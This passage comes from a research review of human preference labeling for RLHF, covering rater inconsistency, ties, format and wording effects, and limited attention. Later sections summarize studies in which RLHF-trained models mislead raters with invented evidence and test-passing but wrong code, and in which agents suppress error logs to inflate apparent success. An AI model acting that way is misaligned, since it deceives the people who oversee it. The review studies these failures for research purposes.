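The experiment does show that a written reason is weak evidence that a rater has thought about the choice. A developer who asks for explanations will often get a plausible one for either answer. Wu also cites earlier work in which people who were misled into thinking they had chosen a different face went on to prefer that face in later choices. This is good support for Slovic's view that people partly form their preferences as they answer.

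### Choosing again after a delay

A researcher can test whether raters hold the preference they record by showing them the same two answers later and asking again. In the three-day repeat in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people chose the same answer 68% of the time. They were judging answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT themselves, and only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about them.

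Raters repeated their strong preferences more often than their slight ones (73.9% against 58.6%), as one would expect, but with only 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, this gap could easily be due to chance. If the repeat used the same five-point scale, a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" would also count as a change of side, which would overstate how often people reversed themselves. Still, the researchers found slight preferences too unreliable to use in testing their own model, and raters didn't repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences either.

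A figure like 68% can't by itself reveal whether people lack opinions or hold mild ones. Suppose everyone leans toward one answer in each pair and picks it 80% of the time. Two choices will then match with probability

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

Now suppose that 36% of choices reflect a fixed view and the other 64% are coin flips, which match half the time by luck:

$$0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

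In the first case every label carries information, and in the second most labels carry none. A third round wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because in both, all three answers would match 52% of the time. Distinguishing them takes many repeats per person.

In the studies with the most repeats, people chose which of two kidney patients should receive the only available organ (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*). In the larger of the two studies, the 52 people analyzed saw six comparisons up to 20 times each over two weeks. These were mixed in with dozens of others, and the order of patients and details was shuffled. Individuals made their usual choice 99.0% to 99.6% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, and 85.8% to 87.9% of the time on pairs that divided people.

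That second range looks much better than the 68% for chatbot answers, but it uses a different measure. Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will give matching answers on two random occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). The average also hides large differences between people. On the contested pairs, some participants always made the same choice and others split their answers evenly, so the group probably included both people with firm views and people choosing almost at random.

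On the contested pairs, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice, by between one and five seconds on average, so haste doesn't seem to explain the wavering. A better predictor was how similarly the person valued the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each detail, such as years of life gained, and then scored both patients with those weights. The smaller the gap between the scores, the less stable the choice. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern for people who have real preferences and express them with some randomness.

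Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favored the same patient, and less consistent when the details were more evenly split. People who took more details into account were also less consistent, which is evidence against treating every inconsistent rater as careless.

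Over the sessions, many of the steadier participants came to rely more heavily on the details they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be fatigue, in which case a developer should prefer the early answers. Or participants could have been working out what they think, in which case the later answers are better. It's impossible to tell which from the choices alone.

These results probably make people look steadier than typical raters are. Only a third of those who passed the attention checks in the larger study completed three sessions, and they were presumably the more diligent ones. Participants also compared patients described by short lists of facts, whereas two chatbot answers may run to hundreds of words, and a rater can notice different things in them on each reading. But who gets a kidney is a hard moral question that few participants are likely to have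 considered before. If people usually had no views on such questions until asked, we would expect far more switching.

People can be even more consistent when the question is narrow and descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs again at least 12 items later, with the sides reversed. They repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point. The delay was short, so memory may have helped. The ratings also measured similarity rather than preference, and a rater can be sure that two texts look alike without knowing which one they like.

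### Clear differences and close calls

Despite these worries, the kidney studies suggest that people answer reliably when one output is clearly better, and Ghafouri and colleagues grant that many RLHF comparisons are probably like this. For example, a rater can prefer a working program to one that crashes without having a settled view of what makes an answer helpful.

The strength of the reply depends on how many training pairs are clear. Developers often compare two outputs from the same model, which tend to be alike. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that two answers from one model were more similar in style and content than answers from different models, and that people scored them closer together. Clear pairs also have less influence as training goes on. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the gradient with respect to the score gap *d* has magnitude 1 − σ(*d*). This is 0.5 when the reward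 model scores the two outputs equally and about 0.05 when it already scores the chosen one 3 points higher. A close pair therefore has a gradient about ten times as large as a clear pair the model has already learned, and raters are most likely to change their answers on close pairs.

Raters without a view cause a bigger problem if they tend to choose the longer output, or the one on the left, than if they answer at random. Random errors mostly cancel out, but a shared tendency makes the labels on close pairs agree with one another, and the reward model will learn to give higher scores for length or position.

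## How the form of the comparison task shapes the answer

Developers who collect comparisons decide whether raters may declare a tie, what question to ask them, and which outputs to show side by side. Each decision can change the labels even if the raters' opinions stay the same.

### Forced choices and ties

Suppose 100 people compare outputs A and B. Forty think A is better, 20 think B is better, and 40 have no preference. If the interface forces a choice and the undecided people split evenly, A gets 60% of the labels. If the undecided people all click the output on the left, A gets 80% when it is on the left and 40% when it is on the right. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these shares correspond to score gaps of about 0.4, 1.4 and −0.4, so the way people break ties can determine which output gets the higher score.

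Allowing ties helps only if the developer uses them. The usual training loss can't handle ties, so Bansal, Dang and Grover (*Peering Through Preferences*, 2023) dropped every "equal" answer before training. Doing the same in the example leaves 40 labels against 20, a share of 67%, and hides that many people had no preference. Counting each tie as half a label for each output gives 60% instead.

Ties can account for much of the disagreement between raters. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two researchers rank AI-written research proposals on ten topics. In comparisons between one system's proposals and its rivals', the two researchers gave the same verdict 44% of the time. In another 46%, one called a tie and the other had a preference, and in only 10% did they pick opposite winners. A forced choice would have turned some of those ties into agreements and others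 into contradictions, and the dataset would not show which agreements and contradictions came from ties.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe the problem with a formula:

$$O = F\,E\,\theta$$

Here θ is the share of people who would endorse each set of answers if they judged carefully, *E* describes their lapses of attention, *F* describes how they pick one answer when they find several reasonable, and *O* is what the dataset records. Suppose the question is whether a comment is toxic. If 30% of people would accept only "yes", 30% only "no" and 40% either, a forced choice can produce anything from 30% to 70% "yes". The labels alone do not reveal θ, because the developer doesn't know *F*. (The model also assumes that everyone resolves doubt in the same way, which is probably too simple.)

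Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to select every answer they consider reasonable. They tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The judge that ranked best in the usual check against human labels performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable answers.

### When several outputs are acceptable

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark individual responses as acceptable or not instead of comparing them. The 107 prompts covered locally contested subjects, and each had three AI-written responses. Three participants judged the responses to each prompt. On 85 prompts (79%), two or more responses each had approval from at least two of the three participants. Keeping only one winner for those prompts would discard at least one response with majority support.

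Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Someone could reasonably accept either date, but a system trained toward a single winner would learn only one.

With only three raters per prompt, the 79% figure could reflect general leniency rather than real consensus on several responses. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If every judgment were random and independent, with a 65% chance of acceptance, a response would get at least two of three votes 72% of the time, and about 80% of prompts would have two or more such responses. A stricter count is also close to chance. All three judges accepted more than one response on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected from random judgments.

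The reasons participants wrote down are better evidence. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business norms. But Chua and colleagues chose these examples themselves. They also intended one response to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced position, but the responses sometimes converged on cautious answers, which would make it easier to accept more than one. They say the sample is not representative of Malaysia.

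A person can also find two responses acceptable and still prefer one, and a comparison would record that preference correctly. Nobody in the study made comparisons, so it cannot show that comparisons would have misrepresented the participants. The study does record whether each output is acceptable, which a comparison can't.

Legitimate disagreement between raters seems to be common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Forcing raters to choose wouldn't remove legitimate disagreement, but would make it harder to distinguish from carelessness.

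### Choosing and rating

Bansal and colleagues tested whether people prefer the same outputs when they rate them as when they choose between them. They used 500 pairs of outputs from a small language model. One group of 13 crowdworkers picked the better output in each pair or called the two equal, while another 13 scored each output separately from 1 to 7. The researchers pooled three workers' answers per item and checked whether the higher-rated output was also the chosen one. The two formats agreed on only 41% of pairs.

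Most of the conflicts were mild. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14% the formats produced opposite winners. Different people used each format, so these figures also include ordinary disagreement between raters. In the same study, agreement between one worker's choice and the pooled choice of three others was 62.7%, with half credit for a tie against a winner. The same scoring gives 63% agreement between the two formats. The comparison is rough, because two pooled choices from three people each should agree more than one person's choice does with a pooled one. Still, much of the apparent effect of format may just be disagreement between raters.

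GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, provides better evidence of a format effect. It judged about 42,000 pairs both by choosing between the outputs and by scoring them separately, and the two judgments matched for 42% of the pairs. The judge was the same in both formats, although a model may not react to format as a person would. Some human raters explained their answers. For one pair, those who chose between the outputs liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the outputs separately marked the dense one down. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, so it's hard to say which qualities each format favors.

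The format in which people give feedback can also change which system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's choices and another on its ratings, then used each to select the best of 64 outputs. When people compared the selected outputs with those of a reference system, the choice-trained model's selections won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's won 39.2%. When people rated the outputs instead, the rating-trained model led by less than one percentage point.

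Later work has not settled whether ratings or direct comparisons are better. Xu and colleagues cite findings that comparisons favor assertive or rhetorically striking outputs, that ratings preserve finer differences in opinion, and that training on several kinds of feedback can work better than training on one. But separate ratings often fail to distinguish two outputs. In *Peering Through Preferences*, people's ratings tied on 41% of pairs and their direct choices on 31%. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that ties were pervasive among AI judges too, and that at least one rating in five differed from the judge's own most frequent score for the same output. A developer who wants to know whether outputs are good needs something like a rating, but direct choices are probably better for detecting small differences between outputs.

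### Separate criteria and the order of outputs

A rater giving an overall verdict has to weigh several qualities against one another, and the label doesn't record the weights. In the study by Ma and colleagues, two researchers ranked proposals on five criteria. They placed one system well ahead of its main rival on novelty and significance but slightly behind on feasibility. Asking only which proposal was better would have hidden that trade-off.

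Some criteria are also easier to judge consistently. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), reviewers compared 30 pairs of texts, deciding separately which text followed the instructions better and which was better written. An AI judge agreed with the reviewer on 19 pairs for instructions and 12 for writing quality. After correcting for chance, agreement on quality was close to zero. Each pair had only one reviewer, so it is unclear whether the AI judged quality badly or other reviewers would have disagreed just as much. When criteria are judged separately, the developer also has to decide how to weigh them.

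The order in which outputs are shown can also affect the choice. Bansal and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice flipped, which happened on 47% of pairs. The newer AI judge in the creative-writing study was more consistent, but reversing the order still changed its verdict on 23% of pairs for instructions and 17% for quality. Making it record component judgments first didn't help. These figures are for AI judges, and the effect on people may be smaller or different.

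Studies usually randomize the order of the options, so a bias toward one side becomes random noise. Like misclicks, this noise makes a preference look weaker than it is but doesn't reverse it.

### The wording of the question

The reworded prompts in PluriHarms showed that people's answers can shift with the wording. Developers can also use wording deliberately to influence answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices match the assumptions of the algorithm that learns from those choices.

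Participants compared short paths in a simple game about a delivery vehicle. They first learned how many points each event was worth, so the researchers knew the true reward. The study concentrated on two preference models, or assumptions about how people turn rewards into choices. Under the summed-reward model, people favor the path that has collected more points so far. Under the regret model, they favor the path that departs less from the best possible play:

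$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \sigma(R_1 - R_2) \quad \text{or} \quad P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \sigma(G_2 - G_1)$$

where *R* is a path's summed reward and *G* its regret.

Suppose each move loses 1 point, a coin is worth 1 and reaching the goal is worth 50. The vehicle starts six moves from the goal, so the best possible total is 44. Path 1 makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, for −2 points so far. Path 2 makes three moves toward the goal, for −3. The summed-reward model gives Path 1 a 73% chance of being chosen. But Path 1 leaves the vehicle nine moves from the goal, so it can finish with 39 at best, a regret of 5, while Path 2 has no regret. The regret model therefore gives Path 1 a chance of less than 1%.

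The researchers tried three interventions. In the first, they showed each path's summed reward or regret beside it, information that a developer wouldn't normally have. In the second, they taught people to calculate one of these quantities and use it to choose between paths. In a follow-up, people learned the rule in one game and then labeled paths in another. The third intervention changed only the question, from the neutral "Which path do you prefer?" to either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

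The table shows how often people chose the path that each model favors, first without the intervention and then with it.

| Intervention | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score or regret | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training in the same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

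Asking about immediate outcomes raised the match between people's answers and the summed-reward model by about ten percentage points, while asking about decision-making had no clear effect on the match with regret. People already leaned toward regret on the neutral question, so there was less room for improvement. Training in regret didn't carry over to the new game either, perhaps because it was tiring. Participants in that group found it harder to focus than those who had learned to add up points. In another follow-up, the researchers added chance to the game and tested a third model based on expected outcomes, but neither reworded question significantly improved the match with its intended model.

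The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten. The significance tests treated each label as an independent observation even though each person gave about 50, so they probably overstate the certainty. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people from the main training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment, mostly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The results may not carry over directly to chatbots, because the preference models are largely the same when raters judge a single output. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the results to matter more for longer tasks.

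### Whether steering makes labels more faithful

Labels that fit a model better aren't necessarily more faithful. A developer could get very predictable labels by telling raters always to pick the longer output, but would learn nothing about what the raters value.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that their interventions leave people's underlying rewards alone and change only how people turn those rewards into choices. In most of their experiments, an algorithm that learned from the steered labels also found near-optimal play under the game's true rewards more often. They considered whether people had merely learned the game better. If so, one group's labels should have fitted both models best, but in the main experiments each group's labels were the best fit only for the model the researchers had steered that group toward.

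This is a good answer for the game, where known points define success. It's less convincing for chatbots, because without an independent record of what raters value, no one can check that training left those values unchanged. Another reason for caution is that some people in the summed-reward group were evidently choosing paths they thought were worse. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, that group averaged only 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for the regret group.

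Their labels may still be faithful answers to the question raters saw, "which path has the highest score so far?", but the labels are poor evidence of which path people thought was better. Steering is therefore safe only if the developer reads the labels as answers to the question raters were trained to answer. The same applies when raters have their own reasons to depart from their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it norms they approved of.

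### Which outputs the rater sees

Even a well-worded question can't reveal a preference about something on which the outputs don't differ. Suppose a rater values both accuracy and religious comfort, and scores an output as

$$r = w_1 \times \text{accuracy} + w_2 \times \text{religious comfort}$$

If both outputs are equally secular, the second term cancels out of the score gap. Every value of *w₂* then fits the rater's label equally well, whether they want religious comfort, dislike it or don't care. More labels on similar pairs won't help estimate *w₂*.

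The delivery game has a version of this problem. In most pairs both paths had three moves, so adding the same amount to the reward for every move would raise both totals equally. The algorithm cannot infer that amount from the labels, but the amount matters because a vehicle that gains points for each move would score highest by driving forever. Labels from people trained in summed reward often led to poor play when the algorithm assumed the same model. Results improved when the researchers added 50 artificially labeled pairs in which one path reached the goal early.

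The chatbot answers people compare often come from one model or from several that behave alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared what people choose with what models write. It surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, showing each person 20 everyday prompts with four possible answers. Two answers were hand-picked to express opposing values and a third to be balanced, while the fourth was a model's default answer. The main analysis used two contrasts from research on world values: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus economic or physical security.

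People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned toward secular and self-expression values, while only 41% of people's scores did. A set of four answers sampled from one model contained a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and a security-oriented one 30% of the time, so people who would have chosen such an answer usually didn't have the option.

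If the prompts were split evenly between the two contrasts, each score averages only about seven choices, so some of the variation between people must be chance. The hand-picked answers may also have made people think about values they would otherwise have ignored. Neither point undermines the finding that the models' answers rarely covered both sides.

Making a model choose its words more randomly did not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues got better results by asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". This raised the shares to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for security-oriented ones. They then tested whether training methods could learn each value from different sets of candidate answers. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples, even samples from 21 models, beat the originals only slightly more often than chance, while those fine-tuned on the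 deliberately varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. An AI judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so this experiment shows what a method can learn from a set of candidates but doesn't test how faithfully people's labels record their values.

Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to collect Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries. In this dataset, 2,582 prompts each have judgments from at least ten people, so researchers can see how opinions divide when the answers really differ.

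Developers still have to choose which differences to include. *CommunityBench* (2026) assembles sets of Reddit comments that vary in popularity and emotional tone, and rejects near-duplicates. Such a set can reveal preferences about tone, but it may not reveal preferences about advice, because comments with different tones can give the same advice. Strong contrasts may also take up raters' time with differences that a finished system would rarely show. If the system's real outputs differ in only one detail, the developer needs comparisons that differ in that detail and raters who notice it.

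## What a comparison misses when raters overlook a difference

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about a medicine, and 52 choose A while 48 choose B. The answers may be about equally good, or B may recommend a dangerous dose in its fourth paragraph, which few raters reached. The Bradley-Terry model assigns a score gap of about 0.08 in both cases, because the labels are the same.

Xing says the first comparison is hard because the answers are close, and the second because the difference is hidden. A developer can safely treat close answers as a tie, but calling it a tie when one answer gives a dangerous dose could hurt someone.

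### A model of limited attention

Xing's model gives the log-odds that a rater picks A over B as

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here Δ is the difference in considered value, meaning how much better A is by the developer's intended standard once a rater has taken in everything relevant. The attention multiplier β, which is never negative, determines how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default tendency η covers everything else that affects the choice, such as the order of the answers, their format or a confident tone. All three can vary from pair to pair.

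In the medicine example, A might be better by Δ = 4. With β = 1 and no default, 98% of raters would choose A. With β = 0.02, the log-odds are 0.08 and only 52% would. If B also sounds more confident and this adds a default of −0.5, A's share falls to 40%.

The model's form comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort. If κ is the effort a rater needs for each unit of information, the theory gives a formula of the same form, with β = 1/κ. But that formula gives the probability of a choice under one set of facts and doesn't determine the overall share of labels across the situations a rater might face. Xing also extends the default to cover order and layout. The paper therefore describes the model as "motivated by rather than derived from" the theory.

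In practice, β reflects skill and eyesight as well as attention. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of a given difference in angle on their choices varied sixfold between participants.

### How correct majorities produce a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can make the fitted scores wrong even if there is no default and most raters are right about every pair. In Xing's example, outputs A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. The number ε is small, and the last two columns use ε = 0.4.

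| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Actual share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% | 75% |

This could happen if B and C share a layout and A has a different one. Raters would then spot C's extra mistake at once, but comparing A with either would take work.

To find the fitted scores, set C's score to 0 and call the other two *a* and *b*. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the maximum-likelihood fit has to predict the right total number of wins for each output. For small log-odds, a share is roughly one half plus a quarter of the log-odds, so matching the wins amounts to matching each output's total log-odds:

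$$(a - b) + a = \varepsilon + \varepsilon, \qquad (b - a) + b = -\varepsilon + 5\varepsilon$$

These simplify to 2*a* − *b* = 2ε and 2*b* − *a* = 4ε, which give *a* = 8ε/3 and *b* = 10ε/3. The fit ranks B above A, although A is the best output and wins both of its comparisons. B's lopsided win over C raises its score by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. Solving the exact equations at ε = 0.4 gives the same order, with scores of about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, so the approximation doesn't cause the misranking.

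If attention were equal on all three pairs, the log-odds would be β, 2β and β, and the fit would reproduce them exactly. When attention varies, the log-odds for A over B and B over C generally don't add up to those for A over C. (Xing finds inconsistencies of this kind in votes from Chatbot Arena, though pooling different voters and prompts can also cause them.)

A default can distort the scores without making the labels inconsistent. Suppose a confident tone adds the same amount to an output's appeal in every comparison. The log-odds are still additive, so the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, but the scores measure value plus confidence. A developer who checks only how well the scores fit the labels won't detect the problem.

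### Why more labels do not help

More labels would make the shares in the table more precise and the fit more likely to produce the wrong order. A different algorithm could avoid this mistake by following the majority on each pair, but no algorithm can recover the considered values from the labels alone.

Maria's choices in the café example fitted many combinations of value gap and β, and allowing for a default adds more. If 62% of raters choose A, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.5, B could still be better by 1 if attention is 0.5 and the default favors A by 1. Xing proves that for any proposed values, some set of defaults makes them fit the data exactly. Ruling out defaults would guarantee that the true majority favors the better option, but the size of each difference would remain unknown.

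Even the direction is expensive to learn when attention is low. Assume there is no default and the developer knows β. To decide which output is better with an error probability of at most α, any method needs at least

$$n \geq \frac{4(1 - 2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2 \Delta^2}$$

labels. The squares appear because a small difference moves the share away from 50% by only about βΔ/4, while the random variation in a share based on *n* labels is about 1/(2√*n*). The two are equal when *n* = 4/(β²Δ²), so halving attention quadruples the number of labels needed.

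When the difference and attention are both 1, 73% of raters pick the better output, and a majority vote among about a dozen raters is right 95% of the time. When attention drops to 0.1, 52.5% pick the better output, and a majority vote needs about 1,100 raters to be as reliable, while at zero attention no number of raters is enough.

This undermines a common rule for choosing which pairs to label. In the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, labels are most informative when raters split evenly, so a developer might buy extra labels for those pairs. But if raters split evenly because nobody can see the difference, the money would be better spent on helping a few of them see it.

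### Evidence that raters miss errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined crowdworkers' judgments of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by language models of the time. One group marked ten kinds of error in 900 outputs, and another scored the same outputs for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less, either because raters cared less about these errors or because they didn't notice them.

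A second experiment tested whether tone affects what raters notice. Researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write assertively, cautiously, in simple language or in complex language. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 outputs, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive outputs. The crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious outputs, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims.

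The researchers' own labels are an imperfect standard because the researchers knew what they were testing for, and they acknowledge that the labels are not strictly unbiased. They also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an output seemed and its quality score, but this may be because better outputs sound more assertive.

The models in that study are long obsolete, but there is later evidence of the same habit. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators who judged chatbot answers over three rounds treated density and the number of references as signs of quality, regardless of whether the references were credible. They missed factual errors in dense answers.

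### Outputs that exploit what raters miss

Training can make hidden errors more common, because an output that hides a mistake earns a higher reward than one that shows it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long passages. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. The judges saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

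RLHF barely improved correctness, but people approved the outputs more often and accepted more of the wrong ones.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

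The judges worked just as hard on the later outputs, using the full three minutes on the questions both times and spending slightly longer on the later programs. But the trained models wrote more consistent arguments for wrong answers and backed them with more convincing invented evidence. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and could pass every test a judge wrote. Judges usually wrote only two or three simple tests, much like the ones used to reward the models in training.

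Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have determined the right answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received no passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being true. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

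Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. The original pattern still didn't return, so the cuts alone don't explain it. The researchers did not repeat the human study or the programming task, where the code had also truncated about a third of the prompts.

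The judgments Wen and colleagues collected are still good evidence that capable people under time pressure accept well-argued wrong answers, but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers. A model that can see the passage can earn a reward more easily by being right. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strong that incentive is in standard training.

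### When raters see only part of what a system did

Raters cannot see some differences, however carefully they look. For example, an AI agent may run dozens of commands and show its user only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF learns in such cases. The analysis assumes that a rater uses what is visible to form a belief about what happened, then prefers the output with the higher expected value under that belief.

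In one example from Lang and colleagues, an agent has to install software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and not trying is worth 0. If the log shows an error, the rater knows the value is −5. If the log contains nothing about the software, the rater might think there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, for an expected value of −0.5. The rater therefore prefers the log without the error, and training teaches the agent to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent makes the rater overestimate what it achieved.

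A suspicious rater creates a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can turn on detailed logs that the rater would rather not read. If the rater assumes that silence means the agent skipped the step, training favors the logs. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification because the agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

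The main theorem in "When Your AIs Deceive You" assumes that what the rater sees depends in a fixed way on what happened. If the behavior that looks best to the rater is not actually the best, and the best behavior looks worse to the rater, then the first must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the second. The theorem assumes a rater who errs only through ordinary random choice and possibly a wrong belief, so real raters may well do worse.

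A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could correct for them, but not always completely. In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages, so labels based on the log can't show how much the rater would object to turning them off. In the second example, the true values can be recovered from the labels. Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four simulated cases. It led to the best behavior in three of them (one by luck), while ordinary RLHF failed in all four. With real raters, the hard part would be finding out what each one believes about the things they can't see.

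When the missing information is about consequences, a developer can simulate them and show them to the evaluator before asking for feedback. Liang and colleagues used this method for the second shopping chatbot in their study. They argue that a chatbot can inflate a buyer's expectations but can't influence a simulation that doesn't see its sales talk. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by exaggerating, even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate. Tests with simulated users on restaurant and course advice gave results in the same direction as the shopping study.

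### Time, practice and expertise

There is little direct evidence on whether giving raters more time would help them catch more errors. Wen and colleagues did not vary their time limits, and Xing lists evaluation time among the things researchers still need to test.

A second look seems to help. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters reviewed existing annotations of errors in machine translations, either their own or someone else's. The revised annotations were better, judged by agreement between separate groups of raters. Agreement can rise without accuracy improving, but the study also planted false error marks in the annotations. On average, raters removed most of them, though a minority of raters often left them in.

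Experts also miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. They gave a planted error a lower agreement score than a correct assessment 77% of the time, so they often had doubts that were too weak to count as a flag. A developer could keep some of that information by recording degrees of confidence instead of yes-or-no answers.

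How much tools help depends on how well raters use them. The students in the programming study could run any test they liked, but they still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after RLHF.

### Help from AI

The most detailed evidence on AI assistance comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked people to check 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker that could search the web 87.7%.

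The AI was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. It was right on 60.5% of them, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Sending only those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine ways of showing people the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Only one significantly improved accuracy. Showing the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and worse on those it had misjudged, and these effects largely canceled out. Showing two opposing AI arguments did not help.

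With the quotations and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of that last gain may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unassisted individual raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the combined system reached 90.3% without assistance. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

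Raters' attitudes toward AI also matter. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected data that an AI had already filled in. Those with a more favorable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected and were less accurate overall.

AI help therefore seems most useful when it shows raters relevant evidence and leaves the verdict to them. In Xing's terms, quotations raise β, while a displayed verdict also adds a default in favor of the AI's conclusion. But these tasks had right answers, and it's less clear what counts as neutral evidence when raters are choosing the kinder of two replies. An assistant that chooses which passages to highlight could steer raters' values without their noticing.

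### What response times reveal

A developer can also record how long each choice takes. Psychologists often explain choice times with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary at +*b* or −*b*. If the evidence drifts toward A at rate *v*, then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(2bv)$$

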